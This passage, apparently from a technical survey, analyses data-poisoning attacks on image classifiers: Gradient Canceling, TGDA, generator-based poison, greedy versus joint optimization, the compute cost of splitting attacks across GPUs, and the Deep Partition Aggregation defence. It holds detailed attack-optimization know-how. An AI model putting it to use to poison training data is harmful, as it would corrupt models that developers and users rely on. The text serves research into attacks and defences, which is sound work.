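$$\min_{D_p}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,g_{tr} + \varepsilon\, g_p\,\big\|^2$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ appears because there are $\varepsilon$ poisoned points for every clean one. If the minimum is zero, the two gradients cancel and $\hat w$ satisfies the stationarity condition for the combined data. Each step moves the pixels of poisoned image $x_j$ by

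$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\, B_j^{\top}\big(g_{tr} + \varepsilon\, g_p\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean points, $\eta$ is the step size, and $B_j$ is the derivative of that image's training gradient with respect to its pixels. The bracket is the part of the gradient that the poison has not yet canceled.

The one-parameter model $y = wx$ shows how this avoids retraining. The clean points are again (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the attacker adds a point at $x_c$ with the label −1. If the target is $w = 0$, the clean gradients there add up to −5 and the poisoned point's gradient is $x_c$, so the total gradient is zero when $x_c = 5$. The attacker can find this value without working out how $w_*$ changes as the point moves. The earlier formula for the retrained parameter, $w_* = (5 - x_c)/(5 + x_c^2)$, confirms the answer because it gives 0 at $x_c = 5$.

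The same holds for a network. Because $\hat w$ stays fixed, so does the clean gradient, and the attacker computes it only once. Each step needs only the poisoned points. The product $B_j^{\top}(g_{tr} + \varepsilon g_p)$ is the derivative, with respect to the image's pixels, of the inner product between the image's training gradient and the bracketed sum, with that sum held fixed. Automatic differentiation finds this product without forming $B_j$. Lu and colleagues say this takes essentially the same computation as a gradient calculation, but a small multiple of that is more realistic because it requires differentiating through a backward pass.

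Lu and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 epochs. If an epoch is one pass over the poisoned points, the attack processes as many images as 30 epochs of ordinary training with a 3% budget, and as many as 1,000 epochs with a 100% budget. These totals leave out the extra work of computing the second derivative, training the clean model and trying other targets.

### Targets that no poison can reach

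In the toy model, a target of $w = -0.5$ is harder to reach. The clean gradients there sum to −7.5, while a poisoned point with the label −1 contributes $x_c - 0.5x_c^2$, which is at most 0.5. One such point can't cancel the clean gradients however long the attacker optimizes it, but 15 copies at $x_c = 1$ can.

Lu and colleagues call parameters "poisoning reachable" if some permitted poisoned data makes the combined gradient zero at those parameters. If the attacker can also choose the label, the single point (1, −8) reaches −0.5, because its gradient there is 7.5. In linear regression with unrestricted points, every target is reachable with any budget above zero, because the attacker can make the gradient of the squared error arbitrarily large. Classification losses generally do not allow this.

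For binary logistic regression, write the labels as $y = \pm 1$ and let $t = y\,\hat w^{\top}x$ be the margin, which is positive when the target model classifies the point correctly. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = -\,\frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{t}}$$

Taking the inner product with $\hat w$ gives a number that depends only on the margin:

$$\hat w^{\top}\nabla_w L = -\,\frac{t}{1 + e^{t}} \;\ge\; -0.2785$$

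The lowest value occurs at a margin of about 1.28. Points with larger margins have little effect because the model already fits them well, and points with negative margins push the other way. The average over the poisoned points can't be below −0.2785 either. If the gradients cancel, then $\hat w^{\top}g_{tr} = -\varepsilon\,\hat w^{\top}g_p \le 0.2785\,\varepsilon$, and so

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\!\left(\frac{\hat w^{\top} g_{tr}}{0.2785},\; 0\right)$$

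The numerator is the rate at which the clean loss rises as the target model becomes more confident in its existing predictions. This rate tends to be large when the model is confidently wrong. Poisoned points whose labels match the model's predictions can support its confidence, but each point contributes only a limited amount.

If the poisoning budget is below $\tau$, the attack cannot reach the target parameters, however much computation it uses. With a larger budget, logistic regression with unrestricted inputs can always be poisoned to the target by adding copies of a single point placed along the direction of the clean gradient. Because the loss is convex, making the target a stationary point also makes it a minimum. On a two-dimensional dataset of 200 points, Lu and colleagues found that Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only once the budget reached $\tau$. Computing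 $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data and no training, so an attacker can rule out unreachable targets with little computation.

### A three-point example

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three training points on a line. The points at 1 and −1 are labeled positive, and the point at 0 is labeled negative. Logistic regression with a slope and a bias learns a slope of 0 and a bias of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. It therefore gives every input a 2/3 probability of being positive, which matches the share of positive points.

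Now take double those parameters as the target. The slope is still 0 and the bias is 1.386, which raises the probability to 4/5. At the target, each positive point contributes −0.2 to the bias gradient and the negative point contributes 0.8. The average is 0.4/3 = 0.133, and the slope gradient is zero. The threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{1.386 \times 0.133}{0.2785} \approx 0.664$$

which Lu and colleagues round to 0.67. With three clean points, this is just under two poisoned points. Two extra positive points at 0 are in fact enough, because four of the five points are then positive, which matches the target's probability of 4/5. One point is not enough, wherever the attacker puts it.

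The attack behaved as predicted. With a budget of 0.52, Gradient Canceling did not reach the doubled parameters at any learning rate tried. When Lu and colleagues divided the target by 1.1, the threshold fell to about 0.51 and the objective went straight to zero.

The doubled parameters classify every input as the original ones do, but the original ones need no poison. The threshold therefore applies to a specific set of parameters, not to a level of accuracy, and an attacker can often lower it by choosing target parameters that give less confident predictions. In MNIST experiments with a 3% budget, halving the target parameters increased the loss of accuracy from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the convolutional network.

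### The threshold for neural networks

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers, so a similar argument gives a minimum budget. Meeting this budget does not guarantee success. The same poison must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, and there may be no image with the features this requires. Even if the gradients do cancel, the target parameters may not be a minimum of the training loss, and a victim that starts training from random parameters may converge to different ones.

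With ten classes instead of two, the constant 0.2785 becomes about 1.10, which makes the proven threshold roughly a quarter as large. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class threshold because it predicted their results better. For their main targets, the two-class threshold is 0.98 on the MNIST convolutional network and 1.29 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so the proven ten-class minimums are about 0.25 and 0.33. Both are far above the 3% budget, so no attack at that budget could have produced the targets exactly. The damage came from poison that only partly canceled the gradient.

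### The 2023 results

Lu and colleagues started with a random sample of clean training images and changed only the pixels, not the labels. They trained each victim model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, using the same random seed for every attack. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The "Target" column gives the loss from editing the parameters directly. Gradient matching is an indiscriminate adaptation of the method from *Witches' Brew*.

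| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Target | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
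| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

Gradient Canceling did more damage than the other attacks in every case, and more than eight times as much as TGDA on the MNIST convolutional network. Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of target parameters. When Lu and colleagues used parameters produced by TGDA as the target, Gradient Canceling with a 3% budget lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.98 points, slightly less than TGDA itself. The other two MNIST models showed the same pattern.

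### What happens when pixels must be valid

The fewer poisoned points an attacker adds, the larger their gradients must be. With 3% poison, the average poisoned gradient must be 33 times as long as the average clean one to cancel the clean gradient. In a linear classifier, an attacker can lengthen a point's gradient by increasing its input values in directions that do not affect the margin. The same approach on images produces pixel values outside the valid range, which an ordinary image file can't store.

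The main MNIST results in the table are for poison with no limits on pixel values. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data. At a 3% budget, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network, from 6.10 to 3.25 for the multilayer perceptron, and from 22.79 to 11.28 for logistic regression. (The unclipped figure for logistic regression differs slightly from the one in the main results.) Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage, but the attack still lowered accuracy much more than TGDA did in its published results.

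Clipped poison was also harder to filter out. Sever, a defence that removes training examples with unusual gradients, reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.55 points for unclipped poison and from 5.87 to 4.36 points for clipped poison. Leaving pixel values unlimited therefore gives an attacker much less advantage against a victim that uses such a defence.

The 2023 paper reports its CIFAR-10 figure of 13.73 points only for unclipped images. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, describe those images as made without explicit constraints. They also tested limits in a different setting, where the victim trains only a linear layer on the features of a frozen ResNet-18. With a 3% budget, the unconstrained poison had values about 100 times as large as the clean data and lowered accuracy by 29.54 points.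 Clipping the pixels and adding a penalty for departing from the original images cut the drop to 2.50 points.

The difficulty was finding acceptable images with the poisoned features, not the target itself. When Lu and colleagues skipped the images and inserted poisoned features directly, a 3% budget lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, close to the target's 36.71. Using a version of feature collision to make the images raised the loss of accuracy to 6.30 points, and to 14.37 when they made the penalty for changing the images five times weaker.

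### The 2025 retest

When Engstrom and colleagues retested Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with valid pixel values, it lowered a ResNet-9's accuracy by less than one point, compared with the 13.73 points reported for a ResNet-18 in 2023.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2023 result to the pixel limits. That is plausible, but the retest also used a smaller network, a modified training procedure and a budget of 2.5% instead of 3%. It also replaced clean images instead of adding to them, although this probably did not weaken the attack. In the 2023 MNIST experiments, replacing images did slightly more damage than adding them, with the convolutional network losing 9.62 points instead of 9.55.

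The size of the fall is harder to explain. Clipping removed at most about half the damage on MNIST, whereas the retest result is at least 93% below the 2023 figure. The frozen-network experiment on CIFAR-10 showed a similar fall of 92%, but it penalised changes to the images as well as clipping them. None of these papers tests the effect of clipping directly by running the attack on the same CIFAR-10 network with and without it and changing nothing else.

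Pixel limits can also change how attacks compare. On the frozen network, Gradient Canceling beat TGDA by 25 points without the limits (29.54 against 4.28), but by only 0.31 points with them (2.50 against 2.19). A ranking from unconstrained experiments is therefore a poor guide for an attacker who has to supply real image files. The same applies to comparisons of computational cost. Gradient Canceling avoids the repeated retraining that the metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues requires, but in the retest only the metagradient attack did substantial damage with valid images.

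## Generating all the poisoned points together

An attacker with a 3% budget on MNIST can add 1,260 poisoned points, and optimizing each of them separately takes more than a thousand times as much computation as making one. In 2022 Lu and colleagues listed eight published indiscriminate attacks, of which two only switched labels and six made one point at a time. An attacker can instead update all the points together, either by adjusting their pixels directly or by training a second network, called a generator, to output them.

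### The cost of one point at a time

A one-at-a-time attack optimizes one poisoned point over many steps, then leaves it unchanged and moves on to the next. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) describes such an attack on linear regression, in which the data used to optimize each new point includes the earlier ones. The computation grows slightly faster than the number of poisoned points because each added point makes the training set larger.

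This growth was hard to see in small experiments. The largest training set in the back-gradient experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues had 1,000 MNIST images, so a 3% budget was 30 poisoned points. With 42,000 images, the attack must generate 42 times as many points, and each epoch of surrogate training takes 42 times as long. If the number of epochs stays the same, the attack needs 1,764 times as much computation. Attacks also looked stronger in small experiments. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the budget at 3%, both the back-gradient attack and the earlier attack on support vector machines became less effective.

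One backward sweep computes the metagradient for every poisoned point, so the points don't have to be generated one at a time. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses such a sweep to update a group of points together, which reduces computation. Once a group is finished, the attack fixes it and starts another, poisoning up to 45% of the training set in total. In the formula $P \times S \times C$, $P$ is then the number of groups.

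### Effects that points have only in combination

Optimizing points separately can also give a weaker attack. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives a small example involving learned indexes. A learned index helps a database find a record by using a fitted model, here a straight line, to predict the position of the record's key in a sorted list. The attacker adds keys to make the line fit badly. Each added key moves every larger key one place down the list.

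Suppose the original keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The table shows the mean squared error of the best-fitting line after the attacker adds one or two keys.

| Added keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12 | 0.298 |
| 37 | 0.298 |
| 12 and 37 | 0.391 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.560 |
| 37 and 38 | 0.602 |

The most damaging single key to add is 12, which does only slightly more damage than 37. A greedy attacker, who makes the best available choice at each step, therefore adds 12 and then 10. But the most damaging pair is 37 and 38. The keys 12 and 37 work poorly together because crowding keys at the low end and crowding them at the high end bend the curve of positions in opposite directions, so the two effects partly cancel.

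Greedy attacks were close to optimal in this setting. In 3,000 cases where Sato and colleagues could compute the best possible attack, the greedy attack always caused at least 93.3% as much error. For larger problems, they calculated an upper bound on the error any attack could cause, which was on average 3% and at most 25% above the greedy result. These results rely on the exact formula for a fitted line, so they do not show how close to optimal greedy attacks are on deep networks.

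Updating all the points together does not guarantee the best combination either, because each point's gradient step treats the other points as fixed. But each point can adjust to the others at the next step, whereas a greedy attack never returns to a finished point. Muñoz-González and colleagues partly dealt with this limitation of greedy attacks in their attack on a convolutional network by going through the ten poisoned images twice, which doubled the computation.

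### Adjusting pixels or training a generator

The simplest way to update many points together is to treat all their pixels as one list of adjustable numbers. For 1,260 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, the list has 987,840 entries. MetaPoison, gradient matching, Gradient Canceling and the metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues all adjust pixels this way, without a generator.

With a generator, the attacker adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network $G_\theta$ that turns a set of starting images $D_0$ into the poisoned points, $D_p = G_\theta(D_0)$. The chain rule then has one more factor:

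$$\frac{dL(D_v, w_*)}{d\theta} = \frac{dL(D_v, w_*)}{dD_p}\,\frac{\partial D_p}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor on the right is the metagradient with respect to the pixels, which the attacker still has to compute or approximate. The second comes from ordinary backpropagation through the generator. A generator therefore adds some work to each metagradient without removing the computationally intensive part.

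The generator has the same number of parameters however many poisoned points the attacker wants. Because all the images share those parameters, an update based on some images also changes the rest. The attacker can also train the generator beforehand to produce realistic images. But it can produce only the images its architecture allows, which may exclude the most damaging ones.

### An early generator attack

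In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) used a generator because they considered the second derivatives in the metagradient too difficult to calculate. They compared it with what they called the direct gradient method, which starts from a trained classifier, updates it on one poisoned image, and measures the loss on a group of clean images. It then changes each input value slightly and measures the loss again, which takes 784 trials for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. After all the trials, it moves every value a small step in the direction that increased the loss.

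The generator was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. In each round it outputs a poisoned image, and the classifier updates on that image. The attack then computes the gradient of the loss on the clean images with respect to their pixels. It weights this gradient by a reward based on how much the loss changed since the previous round, and uses the result to update the generator. Each round needs only one update of the classifier. However, the gradient describes how the loss responds to the clean pixels rather than the poisoned ones, so it is not the metagradient, and only the reward reflects whether the poison is getting better.

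The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image on a GTX 1080 graphics card, and the lowest accuracy the classifier reached. The group size is the number of clean images used to measure the loss, not the number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Group size | Direct gradient | Generator | Speed-up | Lowest accuracy, direct | Lowest accuracy, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4.18 s | 3.84 s | 1.1× | 9.67% | 16.41% |
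| MNIST | 100 | 36.18 s | 3.41 s | 10.6× | 9.64% | 17.03% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 345.85 s | 3.88 s | 89× | 8.84% | 16.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259.60 s | 12.56 s | 21× | 20.81% | 23.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 580.70 s | 11.69 s | 50× | 20.91% | 20.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 s | 14.40 s | 239× | 20.51% | 20.74% |

The direct method slows down with larger groups because it measures the loss on the whole group for every input value, while the generator's time hardly changes. But the generator is up to 239 times faster mainly because the direct method is a slow baseline. Automatic differentiation makes its thousands of separate trials unnecessary, so the table does not show that a generator is faster than a modern metagradient method.

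The attack of Yang and colleagues also made only one poisoned image at a time. With a group size of 100, making 1,260 MNIST images separately would take about 72 minutes with the generator and 12.7 hours with the direct method. Both times grow in proportion to the budget, so the generator reduced $C$ in the cost formula but not $P$. The low accuracies are not comparable with those of later attacks, because the classifier was updated on the poisoned image alone and clean data would have diluted its effect.

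A 2019 attack called pGAN also trained a generator, with a constraint that kept the poisoned points similar to clean ones. When Lu and colleagues tested it on three MNIST models, it lowered accuracy by 0.74 to 2.52 percentage points, compared with 1.11 to 2.79 for their own attack, TGDA.

### How TGDA works

TGDA combines a generator with the inverse-Hessian metagradient to produce all the poisoned points together. Lu and colleagues describe the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the developer, whom they call the defender, follows by training on it. The attacker has an advantage because it can anticipate how the developer will respond.

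The total derivative provides this anticipation because it includes how the poison changes the trained parameters. It is the inverse-Hessian metagradient multiplied by the generator's factor, $\partial D_p/\partial \theta$. TGDA approximates it with conjugate gradient.

Before the attack starts, the attacker trains a classifier on clean data and trains the generator to reproduce its input images. The MNIST generator has three fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 generator is an autoencoder with six convolutional layers. The attacker then feeds the generator as many training images as the budget allows, with their labels. The generator changes the images but not the labels.

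The attack alternates between the two networks. The attacker updates the generator once to increase the validation loss. The classifier, which represents the defender, then takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data together. After 200 epochs, the generator outputs all the poisoned points in one pass, and a new victim model trains on them from scratch.

The attack never retrains the classifier from scratch. After each change to the poison, it trains the classifier for 20 more steps, whereas a full MNIST training run takes 4,200. This saves a great deal of computation, but the classifier doesn't reach the minimum that the inverse-Hessian formula assumes.

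### Does the running time depend on the budget?

Lu and colleagues say that TGDA's running time does not increase with the poisoning budget, because the attacker's update does not depend on $\varepsilon$. They do not report timings at different budgets to confirm this.

The attacker's step takes nearly the same amount of computation whatever the budget. The generator has the same number of parameters whether it makes ten images or 10,000, and the attacker still solves one linear system. With batches of 1,000 images, each step also processes the same amount of data. However, the defender trains on both the clean and poisoned data, so a larger budget adds batches to every epoch. A larger budget also gives the generator more images to process.

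The next table estimates the effect for 42,000 clean images. It assumes that computation is proportional to the size of the training set and leaves out the generator's computation. The one-at-a-time attack takes the same number of optimization steps for each point. The last two columns compare each method only with itself at a 3% budget.

| Budget | Poisoned points | Full training set | All together | One at a time |
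|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,260 | 43,260 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 4,200 | 46,200 | 1.07 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 12,600 | 54,600 | 1.26 | 11 |
| 100% | 42,000 | 84,000 | 1.94 | 49 |

The claim is therefore a good approximation for small budgets. At a budget of 100%, the defender's work per epoch nearly doubles, and the generator has to process as many images as the clean training set contains. An attacker could keep the total time constant by fixing the number of steps instead of the number of epochs, but each image would then be used in fewer updates. Generating the points together still has a very large advantage over one-at-a-time attacks.

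In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger budgets increased TGDA's damage only modestly, and at very large budgets the percentage points of accuracy lost were far fewer than the percentage of poison added. TGDA did more damage than the other attacks at every budget tested. Switching labels, which needs no optimization, had almost no effect even at a 100% budget, lowering the accuracy of the MNIST multilayer perceptron by 0.1 points and that of the convolutional network by 0.07.

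### Attacker steps and defender steps

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps each side takes before the other moves. They report that a round of 20 attacker steps and one defender step takes ten times as much computation as the usual round of one attacker step and 20 defender steps. This implies that one attacker step takes about as much computation as 20 defender steps, so the usual round divides the work roughly equally between the two sides. The computation column below uses this ratio to give the work per round relative to the usual round. The other columns show the percentage points of accuracy lost on MNIST.

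| Attacker steps | Defender steps | Relative computation | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.5 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

Without any defender steps, the attack hardly works, because the classifier never responds to the poison. A single defender step adds very little computation and produces most of the damage. Using 20 steps roughly doubles the computation per round and increases the perceptron's drop in accuracy by about half.

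Taking 20 attacker steps is much harder to justify, since ten times the computation gains only 0.27 points on logistic regression and 0.21 on the perceptron. The result is also somewhat surprising, because Lu and colleagues recommend many defender steps on the grounds that real developers train until convergence, yet the most damaging poison came from an arrangement with only one defender step. Using 20 steps on both sides took the most computation and did less damage than the usual arrangement.

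### Pretraining, restarts and simpler objectives

The next table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST when Lu and colleagues changed other parts of the attack. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Version of the attack | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Generator without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
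| Cold start for the classifier | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Defender leads | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Both sides use the same loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |

Pretraining the generator is worth the compute. The attacker does it only once, in an ordinary training run with no second derivatives. Without pretraining, the attack lost between 62% and 91% of its effect. The generated images also looked different from the clean data, which would make them easier to filter out.

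The standard attack uses a warm start, in which the classifier continues from its current parameters after each change to the poison. The cold-start version goes back to the parameters learned from clean data. It did less damage on all three models, so the warm start seems to be a good choice. The test does not show what full retraining would achieve, however, because every defender step in the paper's cold-start update starts from the clean parameters, so the classifier never moves more than one step away from them.

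When the attacker and defender use the same loss, the attacker tries to increase the training loss that the defender is trying to reduce. The attack then needs no inverse Hessian, because the training loss depends directly on the poisoned images. However, images that are hard to learn can raise this loss without making the model worse on clean data. This simplified attack is more useful for unlearnable examples, where no clean training data remains. In that setting, it lowered a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 16.65% and took 1.8 hours.

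None of these tests compares the generator with adjusting the pixels directly, so they do not show how much of TGDA's success depends on the generator rather than on updating all the points together.

### Limits on larger models and datasets

Generating the points together made it feasible to attack the full MNIST dataset. The attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for the back-gradient attack. But each attacker step still needs an approximate inverse-Hessian product, and Lu and colleagues say that TGDA still requires a lot of computation for deeper models such as ResNets and for larger datasets such as ImageNet. They could run it on a ResNet-18 only by dividing the data among eight processors. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, likewise says that these products scale poorly with the number of parameters.

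The damage was also limited. The 2022 paper's goal for future attacks is to lower accuracy by far more than the budget. The drop in accuracy on neural networks was consistently smaller than the budget only on MNIST, although Lu later wrote that this was true of neural networks in general. On CIFAR-10, a 3% budget lowered accuracy by 4.29 points on a small convolutional network and 5.54 on a ResNet-18.

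The weak results may be partly due to the generator, which Lu and colleagues suggest may not be expressive enough to produce very strong poison for neural networks. The poisoned images it made against logistic regression were visibly distorted, while those it made against neural networks looked almost the same as clean ones. The much stronger metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, but it also computed the metagradient differently and optimized the labels, so the generator may explain only part of the difference in strength.

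## Splitting the data and the work across machines

To run TGDA on a ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into eight parts and ran a separate attack on each, with one graphics processor per part. The split reduced the running time to 162 hours, but it probably saved little computation. Developers can also split the data as a defence, training many models on separate parts so that each poisoned point reaches only one model.

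### Eight attacks on eight parts

Lu and colleagues used 35,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for training and kept the other 15,000 for validation. An even split gives each processor 4,375 clean images, and a 3% budget allows about 131 poisoned points per part, or 1,050 in total. Each processor trains its own generator and its own classifier. For part $i$, the attack solves

$$\max_{D_p^{(i)}}\; L(D_v, w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_i \cup D_p^{(i)},\; w)$$

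The ratio of poisoned to clean data is the same as in the full problem, but each attack leaves out seven-eighths of the clean images and all the poisoned points from the other processors. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they combined the results. Presumably they pooled the eight sets of poisoned points, added them to all the clean data, and trained the victim model from scratch.

This works only if points that harm a model trained on one part also harm a model trained on the pooled data. The damage may not carry over, because networks trained separately on different data end at different parameters. If all eight classifiers ended at the same parameters, those parameters would also be stationary for the pooled data, since the pooled training gradient at any given parameters is the average of the gradients of the eight parts.

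This can fail in the toy model that averages its training data. Suppose two machines each hold nine clean values that average 5, and the validation loss is $(w-5)^2$. One machine adds the value 15, which moves its model from 5 to 6. The other adds −5, which moves its model from 5 to 4. Each attack raises the loss of its own machine's model from 0 to 1. But the 20 pooled values again average 5, so the combined attack leaves the loss at 0. If both machines had added 15, the pooled average would have been 6 and the loss would have been 1.

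The eight attacks on the ResNet-18 did not cancel out like this, since the retrained victim lost 5.54 points of accuracy. Lu and colleagues say that splitting works well in practice, but neither the paper nor its appendix compares split and unsplit runs, even on the smaller convolutional network, so we don't know how much damage the split sacrificed. They ran most of their tests of the attack's design on MNIST, and the description of their published code lists only the convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

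Splitting the data seems likely to make the attack somewhat less effective. The same researchers found that two earlier attacks became less effective as the training set grew, so the damage to a classifier trained on 4,375 images may be greater than the damage to a victim trained on 35,000. An attacker could check this by training one model on the pooled data, which takes little computation compared with the attack.

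Eight processors could also share a single attack. Each would hold the same parameters, process an eighth of every batch, and average its gradients with the others before each update. This would give essentially the same poison as one processor, but the processors would have to exchange data at every training step and every conjugate gradient iteration, whereas processors running separate attacks exchange nothing until the end. In both arrangements, every processor must still hold the whole network in memory.

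### Elapsed time and total work

Eight GPUs running for 162 hours use up to 1,296 GPU-hours, or 54 days on one GPU. The total may be lower because some of the eight runs may have finished early. The attack on the convolutional network took 42 hours on eight GPUs, which is up to 336 GPU-hours, or 14 days on one.

Splitting the data reduces the total computing time only if that time grows faster than linearly with the amount of data. Suppose an attack on $n$ training examples takes time proportional to $n^a$. If the data is split into $m$ equal parts, each part takes $m^{-a}$ of the original time, and all the parts together take $m^{1-a}$ of it. The table shows these times for eight parts when the unsplit attack would take 800 hours on one processor.

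| How the work grows | Example | Wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($a = 0$) | A fixed number of steps on batches of fixed size | 800 hours | 6,400 GPU-hours |
| In proportion to the data ($a = 1$) | A fixed number of epochs | 100 hours | 800 GPU-hours |
| With the square of the data ($a = 2$) | One point at a time, with a fixed percentage budget | 12.5 hours | 100 GPU-hours |

Splitting the data across eight processors most helps attacks that make poison points one at a time. The attacker still makes the same number of points, but the surrogate for each point trains on only an eighth of the data. TGDA runs for 200 epochs, so its work is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and splitting mainly reduces the elapsed time. Any work that every processor repeats in full adds to the total computation. For example, if each of the eight spent ten hours pretraining a generator on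 the complete dataset, they would use 70 more GPU-hours than pretraining it once.

### What can run side by side

| Work | Side by side? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on parts of the data | Yes | Each attack ignores the others, which may weaken the pooled poison |
| Surrogates in an ensemble | Yes, within one update | The attack combines their gradients before it changes the poison |
| Restarts | Yes | The attacker compares the results only at the end |
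| Separate targets | Yes | Each target has its own set of poisoned points |
| Successive training steps | No | Each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced |
| Steps of a backward sweep | No | Each step needs the vector from the step after it in training |
| Successive metagradient steps | No | Each metagradient depends on the latest version of the poison |

In the cost formula $P \times S \times C$, extra machines can divide $P$ and some of the work in $C$, but the $S$ optimization steps must run in order. By the earlier estimate, a hundred metagradient updates take about as much computation as 600 training runs. If a run took two minutes, the attack would take 20 hours. A hundred machines could attack a hundred separate targets in that time, but they could shorten a single attack only somewhat, by splitting each batch among them or by having one machine rerun earlier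 stretches of training from saved states while another differentiates through later ones.

In the Sleeper Agent backdoor experiments, retraining one surrogate four times was a better use of computation than training four surrogates once. But the retrained surrogate's five training runs, including the first, have to happen in sequence, whereas the four surrogates can train at the same time and finish in a fifth of the time. An attacker who is short of time rather than GPU-hours may therefore prefer to train four surrogates.

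### Splitting the data as a defence

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes that developers split the training data into many parts and train a separate model, called a base classifier, on each. All the models then vote on each input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Unlike the attacker in the eight-way split, who pools the poisoned points before training the victim, developers using Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) combine only the models' votes and never the data.

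A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, determines which part the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts, $k$. The result depends only on the example, so adding a poisoned point cannot move any other example to a different part. They also sort the data and fix the random seeds, so a model whose part is unchanged trains exactly the same way. One added or deleted point can therefore change at most one vote.

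Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ on an input $x$. The prediction is certain to stay the same if the attacker adds or deletes at most

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

points. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the lower number. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 models classify an image as a 3, 300 classify it as an 8, and no other digit gets more than 100 votes. A poisoned point can at worst turn one vote for 3 into a vote for 8, which narrows the gap by two, so the prediction withstands 200 added points.

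The guarantee cannot exceed $k/2$ points. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may join a different part. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

### What the guarantee costs

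Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The "Certified changes" column shows how many points can be added or deleted with half the test images still certain to be classified correctly. The last column is the reported training time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes | Training |
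|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 GPU-hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 GPU-hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 GPU-hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None | 5.0 GPU-hours |

Prediction is a bigger computational obstacle than training, because every prediction requires running all the models. Total training computation rises as the data is split into more parts, since each model has some fixed overhead, but with enough processors the whole ensemble could train in under two minutes.

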